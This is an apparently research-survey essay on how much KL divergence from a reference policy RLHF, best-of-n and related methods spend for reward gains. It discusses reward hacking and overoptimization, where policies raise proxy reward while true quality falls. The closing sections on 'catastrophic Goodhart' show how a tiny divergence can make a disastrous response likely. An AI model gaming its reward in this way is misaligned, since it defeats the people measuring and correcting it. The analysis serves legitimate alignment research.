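Suppose a response contains fifty independent choices between two phrases. The reference policy picks each phrase half the time, and the reward is the same either way. If training makes the policy always pick the same phrase, each choice adds ln 2 nats of KL divergence, and all fifty add 34.7 nats without changing the average reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the best possible use of 34.7 nats would raise the average by 8.3 standard deviations.

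Smaller shifts also add up:

| Probability of the favored phrase | KL divergence for fifty choices (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 18.4 |
| 100% | 34.7 |

A reader would hardly notice a probability shifting from 50% to 60%, but the same shift across fifty choices uses more KL divergence than best-of-4. Longer responses contain more such choices, which is one reason a trained policy's divergence tends to grow with length.

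Best-of-n doesn't change the probability of a phrase that has no effect on the reward. The winning response is as likely to contain the phrase as any other response is, so a phrase that starts at 50% stays at 50%.

We can separate the useful part of the divergence from the rest. Sort all possible responses into narrow bands of nearly equal reward, and write π(b) for the probability that the optimized policy's response falls in band b. Then

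KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL between the distributions over bands + Σ π(b) · KL within band b.

The first term measures how far the policy has moved probability from one band to another, and only this movement can noticeably change the average reward. The second term measures how much the policy has rearranged probability among responses that score about the same. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every response in a narrow band by almost the same factor, so its second term is close to zero. In the phrase example, the second term accounts for all 34.7 nats.

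### How training causes them

One cause is that the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. An update that makes a high-scoring response more likely also makes all of its wording more likely, including the parts that didn't affect the score. Suppose a batch contains eight good responses, and each uses one of two equally good phrases at random. The split is uneven 73% of the time, and the update then favors whichever phrase appeared more often. Over many batches, these shifts only partly cancel.

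*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) offers some evidence that reinforcement learning gains more reward per unit of KL divergence when it has better information about individual tokens. The paper compares ordinary training with a method that spreads the reward over the response. The dense reward gave a higher score at almost every KL divergence. Both methods used reinforcement learning, so at least some of the extra KL divergence comes from how developers train the policy and is avoidable.

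A second cause would remain even with unlimited samples. Suppose a prompt has two passing responses, A with a probability of 40% and B with 20%, and a failing response with the other 40%. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Gradient ascent on the pass rate raises each passing response's score in proportion to its current probability, so A's score initially rises twice as fast as B's. When the policy passes 99% of the time, it gives A 88% of the time and B only 11%. It has then used 0.59 nats of KL divergence, while keeping A twice as likely as B would have used 0.46.

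A theoretical result suggests that reinforcement learning need not use more KL divergence than best-of-n. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that with a pass/fail reward, reinforcement learning can converge to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the starting policy restricted to its passing responses, if the model can represent that policy, and best-of-n approaches it too.

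The proof covers an idealized form of training that repeatedly selects the passing responses and refits the policy to them. The fitting errors must have a finite sum, a condition that the small gradient steps in the example do not meet. The proof also assumes a family of policies with a convenient mathematical structure, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid wasting KL divergence in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an actual training run will.

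A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves answers to one prompt can also change the wording of answers to many others, whether or not those changes improve the reward.

### How KL grows during training

Doubling the number of samples in best-of-n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps gives about four times the divergence.

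KL divergence grows with the square of the number of training steps, as expected if each step moves the policy a similar distance in a similar direction. The total distance then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of distance. If the steps went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL divergence would grow only in proportion to their number. The quadratic growth therefore suggests that random noise is not the main source of movement. Much of the movement may come from patterns that training keeps strengthening, such as a particular way of opening an answer.

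Steady movement in one direction would also produce the roughly linear relationship that Bai and colleagues found between reward and the square root of KL divergence. When they trained and evaluated models of different sizes with the same reward models, the lines were roughly parallel. If that holds generally, training a small model could help predict the reward a larger one will reach at a given KL divergence.

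Bai and colleagues suggest that training along the straight part of the curve may resemble simply selecting among responses the model could already give. They also make what they call a bolder guess, that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at each KL divergence.

For normally distributed rewards, the maximum possible gain is a straight line when plotted against the square root of KL divergence, but a policy can also follow a straight line well below that maximum. If a constant tenth of the divergence moves probability between reward bands and the rest is drift, the best possible gain is still proportional to the square root of KL, with a slope only 32% as steep. A straight line therefore doesn't show that training is efficient, and a method with less drift could gain more reward at the same KL divergence.

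### What a KL penalty changes

Penalizing KL divergence in the training objective should reduce the drift by discouraging changes that increase divergence without earning reward. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but produced no measurable improvement in gold reward.

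Policies trained with different KL penalties, or with none, had about the same gold reward at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. A strong penalty made the divergence level off during training, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect on gold reward to stopping an unpenalized run early. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

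Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They mostly used default settings for their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO limited how far each update could move from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slowed movement away from the reference policy. They do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

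Many developers use a penalty, and some experiments suggest that it does more than early stopping would. Ziegler and colleagues needed one to keep their model's text coherent. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed the link to the reference policy from their method and kept only a penalty on moving away from the current policy. The model began writing unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. He and colleagues did not check whether stopping earlier would have prevented this, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one from 2022.

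Stopping a run as soon as it reaches a target KL divergence can also miss a better policy that comes later. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the KL divergence under ordinary training rose too far and then came back down while the reward improved.

The KL penalty can also be so small that it does almost nothing to discourage drift. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their policies typically stayed below 100 nats. With that coefficient, the 34.7 nats in the phrase example reduce the training objective by only 0.035 reward points. A reward difference of that size corresponds to a person preferring one response 50.9% of the time instead of 50%.

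### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Another approach is to train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution directly. If this worked perfectly, a single draw from the trained model would have the same reward and KL divergence as best-of-n, without needing n draws. Two methods with this aim are BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, and *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024).

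Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is itself the solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. For continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by

n · u^(n−1) = n · e^((n−1) · ln u).

The best-of-n distribution is a tilted policy with ln u as the reward and a temperature of 1/(n−1). Reinforcement learning could therefore reach this distribution if training found the exact optimum, and it would then use no more KL divergence than best-of-n.

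Using ln u as the reward emphasizes avoiding bad responses more than finding excellent ones. Moving a response from the 1st to the 10th percentile raises ln u by 2.3, while moving it from the 50th to the 99th raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method less prone to reward hacking.

The penalty in this problem is also much stronger than the one Bai and colleagues used. For n = 8 the coefficient is 1/7, so a KL divergence of 34.7 nats would subtract about 5 points. A policy could gain at most 1 point, because ln u averages −1 under the reference policy and can't exceed zero. A policy with that much divergence would therefore do far worse on this objective than the reference policy.

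In practice, training only approximates this solution. Sessa and colleagues estimate a response's percentile by comparing the response with other draws from the reference policy, using 16 draws per prompt in their summarization experiment. Their training objective combines KL(best-of-n ‖ π), which they reduce by supervised training on the winning responses, with KL(π ‖ best-of-n), which they reduce with policy-gradient updates. With n = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences and raised the log percentile about as much as the policy-gradient part alone. Supervised training alone raised it less.

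To imitate best-of-n for a large n, developers repeatedly train the policy to imitate best-of-n for a small n. Taking the best of 2 draws from a policy that already produces best-of-2 responses gives best-of-4, so ten exact rounds would give best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. But each round starts from the previous trained policy and inherits any drift, so developers have to measure the KL divergence from samples instead of calculating it from n.

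Sessa and colleagues report that the full method, tested on Google's Gemma models, achieves a better reward–KL frontier than standard reinforcement learning algorithms. This supports the idea that a better training target reduces wasted KL divergence. However, the comparison is with other trained policies, so it does not show how close the method comes to the best-of-n frontier.

As a baseline, He and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, repeatedly fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the best of 4 of its own responses. The fine-tuned model had a win rate of only 49.8% against the original on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for response length. Exact best-of-4 would win 80% of comparisons judged by the reward model that selects the responses. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because GPT-4-Turbo judged the benchmark. The shortfall could come from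 incomplete imitation, the reward model, or both.

### A better frontier on a different scale

He and colleagues propose a method they call Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). It penalizes two divergences, one from the reference policy ρ and one from the current policy π_t, which changes as training proceeds:

α · KL(π ‖ ρ) + (1−α) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The penalty is meant to let the policy move further from the reference policy while keeping each update stable. As training improves π_t, the penalty pulls the policy toward a blend of the reference policy and a better policy.

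He and colleagues tested DAR on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, and plotted its reward–KL frontier against those of PPO and two other common reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO. DAR appeared to get more reward at a lower divergence on all three tasks, but its divergence is plotted on a different scale. For DAR, they plot the weighted combination with α = 0.1, which counts the distance from the reference policy at a tenth of its value. The other algorithms penalize only the distance from the reference policy.

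If a DAR policy is 40 nats from the reference policy and 1 nat from the current one, its weighted divergence is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 nats. The true KL divergence from the reference policy could be up to ten times the weighted value, so the plot can't show that DAR gains more reward per nat than the other methods.

A version of PPO that He and colleagues trained with α = 0.9 provides better evidence for the idea of two penalties. Even if they plotted this version by the weighted combination, its true divergence would be at most 11% higher than shown. On helpfulness, it had a better frontier than ordinary PPO and won 90.4% of comparisons with the initial model, compared with 80.9% for ordinary PPO.

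Some of that difference may come from tuning. He et al. found that PPO was sensitive to its settings and not competitive with the other algorithms. They trained the new version with a higher learning rate and fewer passes over each batch.

DAR's average win rate over the initial model was 92.4% across the three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the next best of the reinforcement learning algorithms. These results favor DAR as a training method, but they don't measure how much reward it gains per nat of KL divergence. The frontier plots have no curve for best-of-n, so they don't show how much of the original gap remains.

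### Training on tasks with checkable answers

For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and many developers train reasoning models on this signal instead of a learned reward model. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source system that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The system has no KL penalty, on the grounds that long reasoning can take a model far from its starting distribution and that restricting this movement is unnecessary. Checking answers also leaves less room for reward hacking than using a learned reward model.

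Drift can add up over a long chain of reasoning. An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. If the model already solves a problem 20% of the time, always solving it requires only 1.6 nats. A large divergence after reinforcement learning on long reasoning is therefore not evidence that so much divergence was necessary for the improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on tasks of this sort. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. In the mathematics and science experiments, the supervised models learned from correct answers written by other models.

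At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the policy less than supervised training on someone else's answers did, and it preserved more of the policy's performance on unrelated benchmarks. It still uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same reward.

To find out why, four training methods were compared on the science questions. The two that learned from the model's own responses reached a given accuracy with less KL divergence than the two that learned from outside responses. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference. One of the two methods that used less KL divergence trained the model only on its own correct answers, which is close to repeatedly selecting from the model's current distribution.

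The extra divergence had a drawback besides using up the KL budget. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its other abilities. They mainly used KL(ρ ‖ π), the reverse of the usual direction. A quadratic curve in this measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. In a small image task it explained 96%, compared with 93% for a curve in KL(π ‖ ρ).

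In the image task, a policy can change without earning more reward. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. Its initial training had taught it to spread its labels equally over the five digits of each parity. A policy that labels every even digit "0" is just as accurate as one that keeps the equal spread, but if the starting network is perfectly accurate, its KL divergence from that network is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, higher on those images.

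Shenfeld and colleagues trained some networks on arbitrary labels and others on the correct labels closest to the original distribution. The closest labels caused less forgetting than either the arbitrary labels or reinforcement learning. So even in this simple task, reinforcement learning appears to have moved the network further from the original distribution than it needed to.

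## How much useful improvement has a small budget bought in practice?

In published experiments, a few nats of KL divergence have often been enough for a large improvement. People preferred best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, at a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats. On a benchmark of real software issues, keeping the best of 250 attempts raised the share of issues fixed from 16% to 56%, at a KL divergence of at most 4.53 nats. Gains this large depend on a reliable way to recognize good answers and on a starting model that already gives them fairly often.

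Nobody measured the divergence in these best-of-n experiments. The figures are upper bounds, worked out from n with the formula ln n − (n−1)/n.

### Answers that people compared

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing sources. The models first learned to copy human demonstrations. The researchers then trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and optimized against them with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They compared the results with answers from the model trained only on demonstrations. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time.

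On the usual reward scale, where an answer that scores one point higher is preferred 73% of the time, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 points for best-of-64 and 0.32 points for reinforcement learning. Doubling the number of parameters in the starting model added only about 0.09 points, in a noisy trend that Nakano and colleagues measured with a separate reward model. If that trend continued, matching the gain from best-of-64 would take about eight doublings.

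Best-of-64 should win about 98.5% of comparisons with the starting model when its own reward model scores the answers. People chose its answers much less often, partly because the reward model makes mistakes and partly because people disagree about which answer is better. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The starting model had learned by copying the demonstrators, so Nakano and colleagues would not have expected imitation alone to be preferred to the demonstrators' answers more than 50% of the time.

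The result isn't a clean test of reward per nat, because 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model then chooses among the finished answers. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, which may have made it less reliable on answers from reinforcement learning. Applying best-of-n to the policy from reinforcement learning gave little improvement over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to select from.

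According to OpenAI, even best-of-4 sampling significantly increased human preference for the model's outputs. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.64 nats.

In the summarization project, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning to human-written ones 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large reached only 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, or 65% after a correction for the length of its summaries. The smaller policy used 18 nats of divergence and the larger one 14, both far more than best-of-64 uses.

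Much of that divergence was probably unnecessary. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal average reward, people judged the summaries about equally good, although the reinforcement learning policy was further from the supervised model. They give no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell from it how many nats would have been enough.

Their runs also show how hard it is to set a budget through the penalty coefficient β. With one reward model, the final divergence rose from 3.8 nats at β = 0.10 to 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05.

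The improvement from a given KL budget also depends on the score used to choose among samples. Stiennon and colleagues tried ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, as the score in best-of-n. Quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with their learned reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

### OpenAI's figure of 10 nats

In 2022, OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarization, its researchers could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and training methods would allow much larger divergences.

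The figure comes from the researchers' experience, and the post gives no data for it. Policies can also move further and still do well. The final summarization policies had moved 14 and 18 nats, and people still preferred their summaries to human-written ones. Either that reward model could be optimized further than usual before quality peaked, or quality falls slowly after the peak, as it does in the experiments with synthetic gold rewards. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, taking one of them to 250 nats. With enough optimization, the summaries became bad, and people liked them less even as their reward model scores rose.

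Best-of-n probably needs less than 10 nats to match the reward that reinforcement learning reaches at 10 nats, because part of reinforcement learning's divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

### When a program can check the answer

When a program can check a task's answers, there is little doubt about what counts as an improvement. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the n draws. Coverage equals the success rate of best-of-n with a perfect checker. For coding tasks, researchers usually call it pass@k, where k is the number of tries. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures for a coding model from the Qwen2.5 family.

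| Task | Model | One draw | n draws | n | KL, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 29.6% | 5 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% | 250 | 4.53 |
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.1% | 54.1% | 128 | 3.86 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.1% | 51.0% | 128 | 3.86 |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 | 8.21 |
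| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 | 8.21 |
| CodeContests | Pythia, eight sizes | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 8.21 |

SWE-bench Lite consists of real issues from GitHub projects, which the model has to fix by editing the code. CodeContests and LiveCodeBench contain programming problems, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

On SWE-bench Lite, going from one attempt to five used 0.81 nats and raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, or about 17 points per nat. Going from five attempts to 250 used another 3.7 nats and added 26 points, or about 7 per nat. The success rate with 250 attempts was higher than that of the best single-attempt system of the time, which fixed 43% of the issues. Five attempts were enough to beat single attempts by two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

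The true average divergence is lower than the values in the table's last column because ties reduce it. When every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, selection doesn't change the policy, so only problems that a model solves some of the time add to the divergence. The Pythia models never solved a CodeContests problem, so selecting from 10,000 draws produced a divergence of zero nats.

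Real checkers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues could give different results for the same solution. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. These experiments also used the same tests to pick the winning answer and to grade it. A developer fixing a new bug usually has weaker tests, and some attempts will pass them without fixing the bug.

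### When no program can

Brown and colleagues also tested ways of choosing answers without a perfect checker. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solve problems from MATH and selected among its answers in three ways: taking the most common answer, taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores.

| Answers drawn | Best-of-n KL, at most (nats) | Perfect checker | Method that improved most |
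|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 draws allows up to 4.6 more nats of KL divergence. With a perfect checker, the extra draws would have solved another 15.5% of the problems. The three methods available solved at most another 0.9%, and all leveled off at around 100 draws.

Voting fails on hard problems because a correct answer that appears once in 100 draws will never be the most common one. A reward model could in principle pick it out. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to easier problems, all with correct final answers, and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, so a better reward model would have had sound reasoning to detect.

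With that reward model, these results suggest that raising the KL budget above about 3.6 nats would have added almost no improvement, even though the language model was already writing correct answers to nearly every problem.

### Why the starting model matters

If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, always solving it requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, so the same budget reaches a higher success rate when p is larger. For example, 2 nats can raise a success rate of 10% to 95%, but can raise a rate of 0.1% only to 39%. Best-of-n would need about 28 draws to achieve the first improvement and about 490 to achieve the second.

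An average success rate can hide large differences between problems. If DeepSeek's model had the same 15.9% chance of fixing each SWE-bench Lite issue, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. Five attempts fixed only 29.6%, because the model usually succeeded on some issues and had little chance on many others. The first few draws help with problems the model almost solves reliably, and later draws gradually reach harder ones.

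When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of draws, models from the same family gave curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways. Going from one level of coverage to another therefore takes roughly the same multiple of draws for a weak model as for a strong one and, once n is large, about the same number of extra nats. A stronger model reaches a useful level with a smaller budget because it starts further along the curve, not necessarily because its coverage rises faster.

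Training data can matter more than model size. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the CodeContests problems within 10,000 samples, while none of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Some of Pythia-160M's 57% score on MATH is probably luck, so it is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Such a small model rarely solves a problem in one draw, but the benchmark grades only the final answer, and in 10,000 draws even a poor model can guess many short answers.

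### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the success rate of a single attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it adds new solutions or only makes the reference policy's existing solutions more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k tries, before and after training, across several model families and training algorithms on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. If training adds solutions, the trained model should solve more problems even when both models get many tries. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but the starting models did better with many. The starting models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation,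 in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new lines of reasoning.

Bagirov and colleagues found the same pattern on coding problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely than on short-answer math problems. They trained their Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed.

| Benchmark | Model | One try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
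| CodeContests | Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests | After training | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | After training | 26.8% | 49.3% |

On CodeContests, using a perfect checker to select from 128 samples from the untrained model improved results about seven times as much as training did. It also worked better than training the model first and then selecting from 128 samples.

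Training can raise the success rate for one try while lowering the rate for 128 tries. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate for one try rises from 26% to 45%. But the share of problems solved within 128 tries falls from 96% to 56%, because the model now rarely produces a correct solution to the harder half. Bagirov and colleagues did find less variety in their model's answers after training.

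The choice of reward also made a large difference. Training with a reward only for programs that passed every test lowered the single-try success rate on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2%.

Part of the loss at large k may come from the training objective. Standard training maximizes the success rate p of a single try, so a small increase in p counts the same on every problem. The chance of success within k tries is 1 − (1−p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1−p)^(k−1). Training for success within 8 tries (pass@8) therefore counts a small increase in p about 120 times as much on a problem with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. Bagirov and colleagues trained for a version of this objective that allows partial credit, the expected highest reward among k answers. They improved it by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods, and also improved results at smaller k.

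*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) replies more directly. It argues that curriculum reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can do. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This could help because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on harder ones enough for learning to start.

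The two sides disagree less sharply than it seems, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. A "new" solution is one the starting model would give so rarely that nobody would find it by sampling. We can therefore restate the question as how many nats of KL divergence it takes to solve a problem every time. It takes at most 4.9 nats if the starting model solves the problem once in 128 tries, and 20.7 nats if it succeeds once in a billion.

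If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer with a good checker can get most of what reinforcement learning offers from a small KL budget. But if training can make one-in-a-billion solutions reliable, which takes about 20.7 nats, a limit of a few nats on every prompt would rule out some of the most valuable improvements. A limit on the average would be less restrictive, since 20.7 nats on 5% of prompts adds only about 1 nat to the average.

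The coding results favor Yue and colleagues, but the declines at 128 tries are small (1.7 to 2.5 percentage points) and come from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Longer training on more varied problems could give a different result.

### How budgets add up over many steps

When an agent makes many choices during a long task, the divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Best-of-4 sampling has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, so using it at each of 100 steps gives at most 64 nats. It can also make a particular sequence of actions up to 4^100 times as likely, a factor of about 10^60.

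By selecting at each step, the agent needs only 400 single-step draws to reach a KL divergence of 64 nats. To reach the same divergence by choosing among complete sequences, it would have to draw about 10^28 of them. Step-by-step selection produces less divergence if many steps have only one sensible action, because selection then changes little.

The experiments with WebGPT and SWE-bench Lite avoided this problem by selecting once among complete attempts. A WebGPT attempt could include up to 100 browsing actions, but best-of-64 still added at most 3.17 nats of KL divergence. Using best-of-64 at every action could have added up to 317 nats. Selecting among complete attempts works only if the agent can make many of them and discard the failures, as it can when editing a copy of some code but not after sending an email.

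A developer who wants to select at each of 100 steps can use best-of-2 at only 16 of them without exceeding 3.17 nats of KL divergence. Keeping the largest density ratio at 64, as best-of-64 does, reduces that to six steps.

### Selecting block by block

Developers can also apply best-of-n to one block of text at a time. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score unfinished text by the reward the completed response is likely to get. The language model writes several candidates for the next block, the scorer picks the best one, and the language model continues from there. For the same number of candidates, this takes about as much computation as ordinary best-of-n. The user also sees text sooner, since the first block is ready before the rest is written.

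According to Beirami and colleagues, selecting block by block generally reaches similar combinations of reward and KL divergence to selecting among complete responses, with about a tenth as many samples. Most of the reduction in samples arises because the divergences from the blocks add up. Best-of-4 on each of four blocks produces a divergence of up to 2.55 nats, about the same as best-of-34 on complete responses. Selecting by block therefore reduces computation while leaving the reward gained per nat about the same.

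The saving also weakens two protections that ordinary best-of-n provides. At 2.55 nats, best-of-34 can make a response at most 34 times as likely, while best-of-4 on four blocks can make it up to 256 times as likely. The computation required also no longer keeps the divergence small. With best-of-4 on 50 blocks, a developer can reach 32 nats, far beyond the limit for best-of-1,000, while generating only as much text as four complete responses.

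## Does a small KL divergence prevent a large loss of true reward?

A small KL divergence does not rule out a large loss of true reward. A policy within 0.02 nats of the reference policy can make a disaster a billion times as likely. A KL budget limits the loss only if extreme losses are rare enough under the reference policy, and developers can't confirm that by sampling. Best-of-n protects better than a small KL divergence alone, because it also limits how much more likely any single response can become.

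### A billion-fold increase for 0.02 nats

Suppose the reference policy gives a disastrous response once in 10^12 draws, and an optimized policy gives it once in 1,000. All other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(10^9) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The disaster's density ratio is 10^9, but its logarithm is only 20.7. That logarithm has a weight of 0.001 in the average, so the disaster adds about 0.02 to the KL divergence. The other responses' probabilities have barely changed, so they add almost nothing.

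Best-of-4 can have a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, about 32 times as much, but it can at most quadruple the disaster's probability, to 4 in 10^12. A policy that used all 0.64 nats to make the disaster more likely could cause it 2.8% of the time.

If the disaster reduces true reward by a million points, the average loss from it is a millionth of a point under the reference policy, at most four millionths under best-of-4, and 1,000 points under the policy at 0.02 nats.

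A safer reference policy helps less than one might expect, because the KL divergence needed to make a disaster likely grows only with the logarithm of the disaster's rarity under that policy.

| Original probability | Cost of raising it to 0.1% (nats) | Cost of raising it to 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 10^−12 | 0.020 | 0.22 |
| 10^−100 | 0.22 | 2.2 |

A developer who estimates the divergence from samples could also miss the change. A sample of 100 responses from the optimized policy has a 90% chance of not including the disaster, and the estimated divergence is then slightly below zero.

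### When a KL budget does limit the loss

The limits on reward gains also apply to losses. If the reference policy's true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of it loses at most σ√(2K) on average. If those rewards lie within a fixed range, the average loss is at most √(K/2) times the width of the range. At 0.02 nats, these limits are 0.2 standard deviations and a tenth of the range.

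The disaster example is consistent with both limits. The first doesn't apply because the losses are far from normally distributed. Their standard deviation is 1 point, and a normal distribution with that spread would practically never produce a loss of even 20 points, but the example includes a loss of a million. The second limit does apply, but it still allows a loss of 100,000 points, a tenth of the million-point range.

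Whether a small KL divergence prevents a large loss of true reward therefore depends on how quickly losses become rarer under the reference policy as they get larger. Researchers have studied the same question in more detail for the errors of the proxy reward.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

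The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the original probability of exceeding the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

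Take a proxy reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL (nats) | Proxy reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

The middle row has the same probabilities as the disaster example. If the new probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/t, the gain itself grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero.

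If the true reward V is light-tailed, the most it can gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence, so the policy ends up with enormous proxy reward and no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that the gain in true reward disappears. True reward falls a lot only if the responses with the biggest errors are also extremely harmful, as in the first example.

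The result also applies to language models that write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but the argument still works if the rare scores are large enough.

Optimizing a proxy with a KL penalty raises true reward when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. The tilted policy multiplies probabilities by e^(U/β), where U is the proxy reward and β is the penalty weight. Since U is the sum of true reward V and error X, this factor equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, e^(V/β) raises true reward exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true reward then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if true reward has no maximum.

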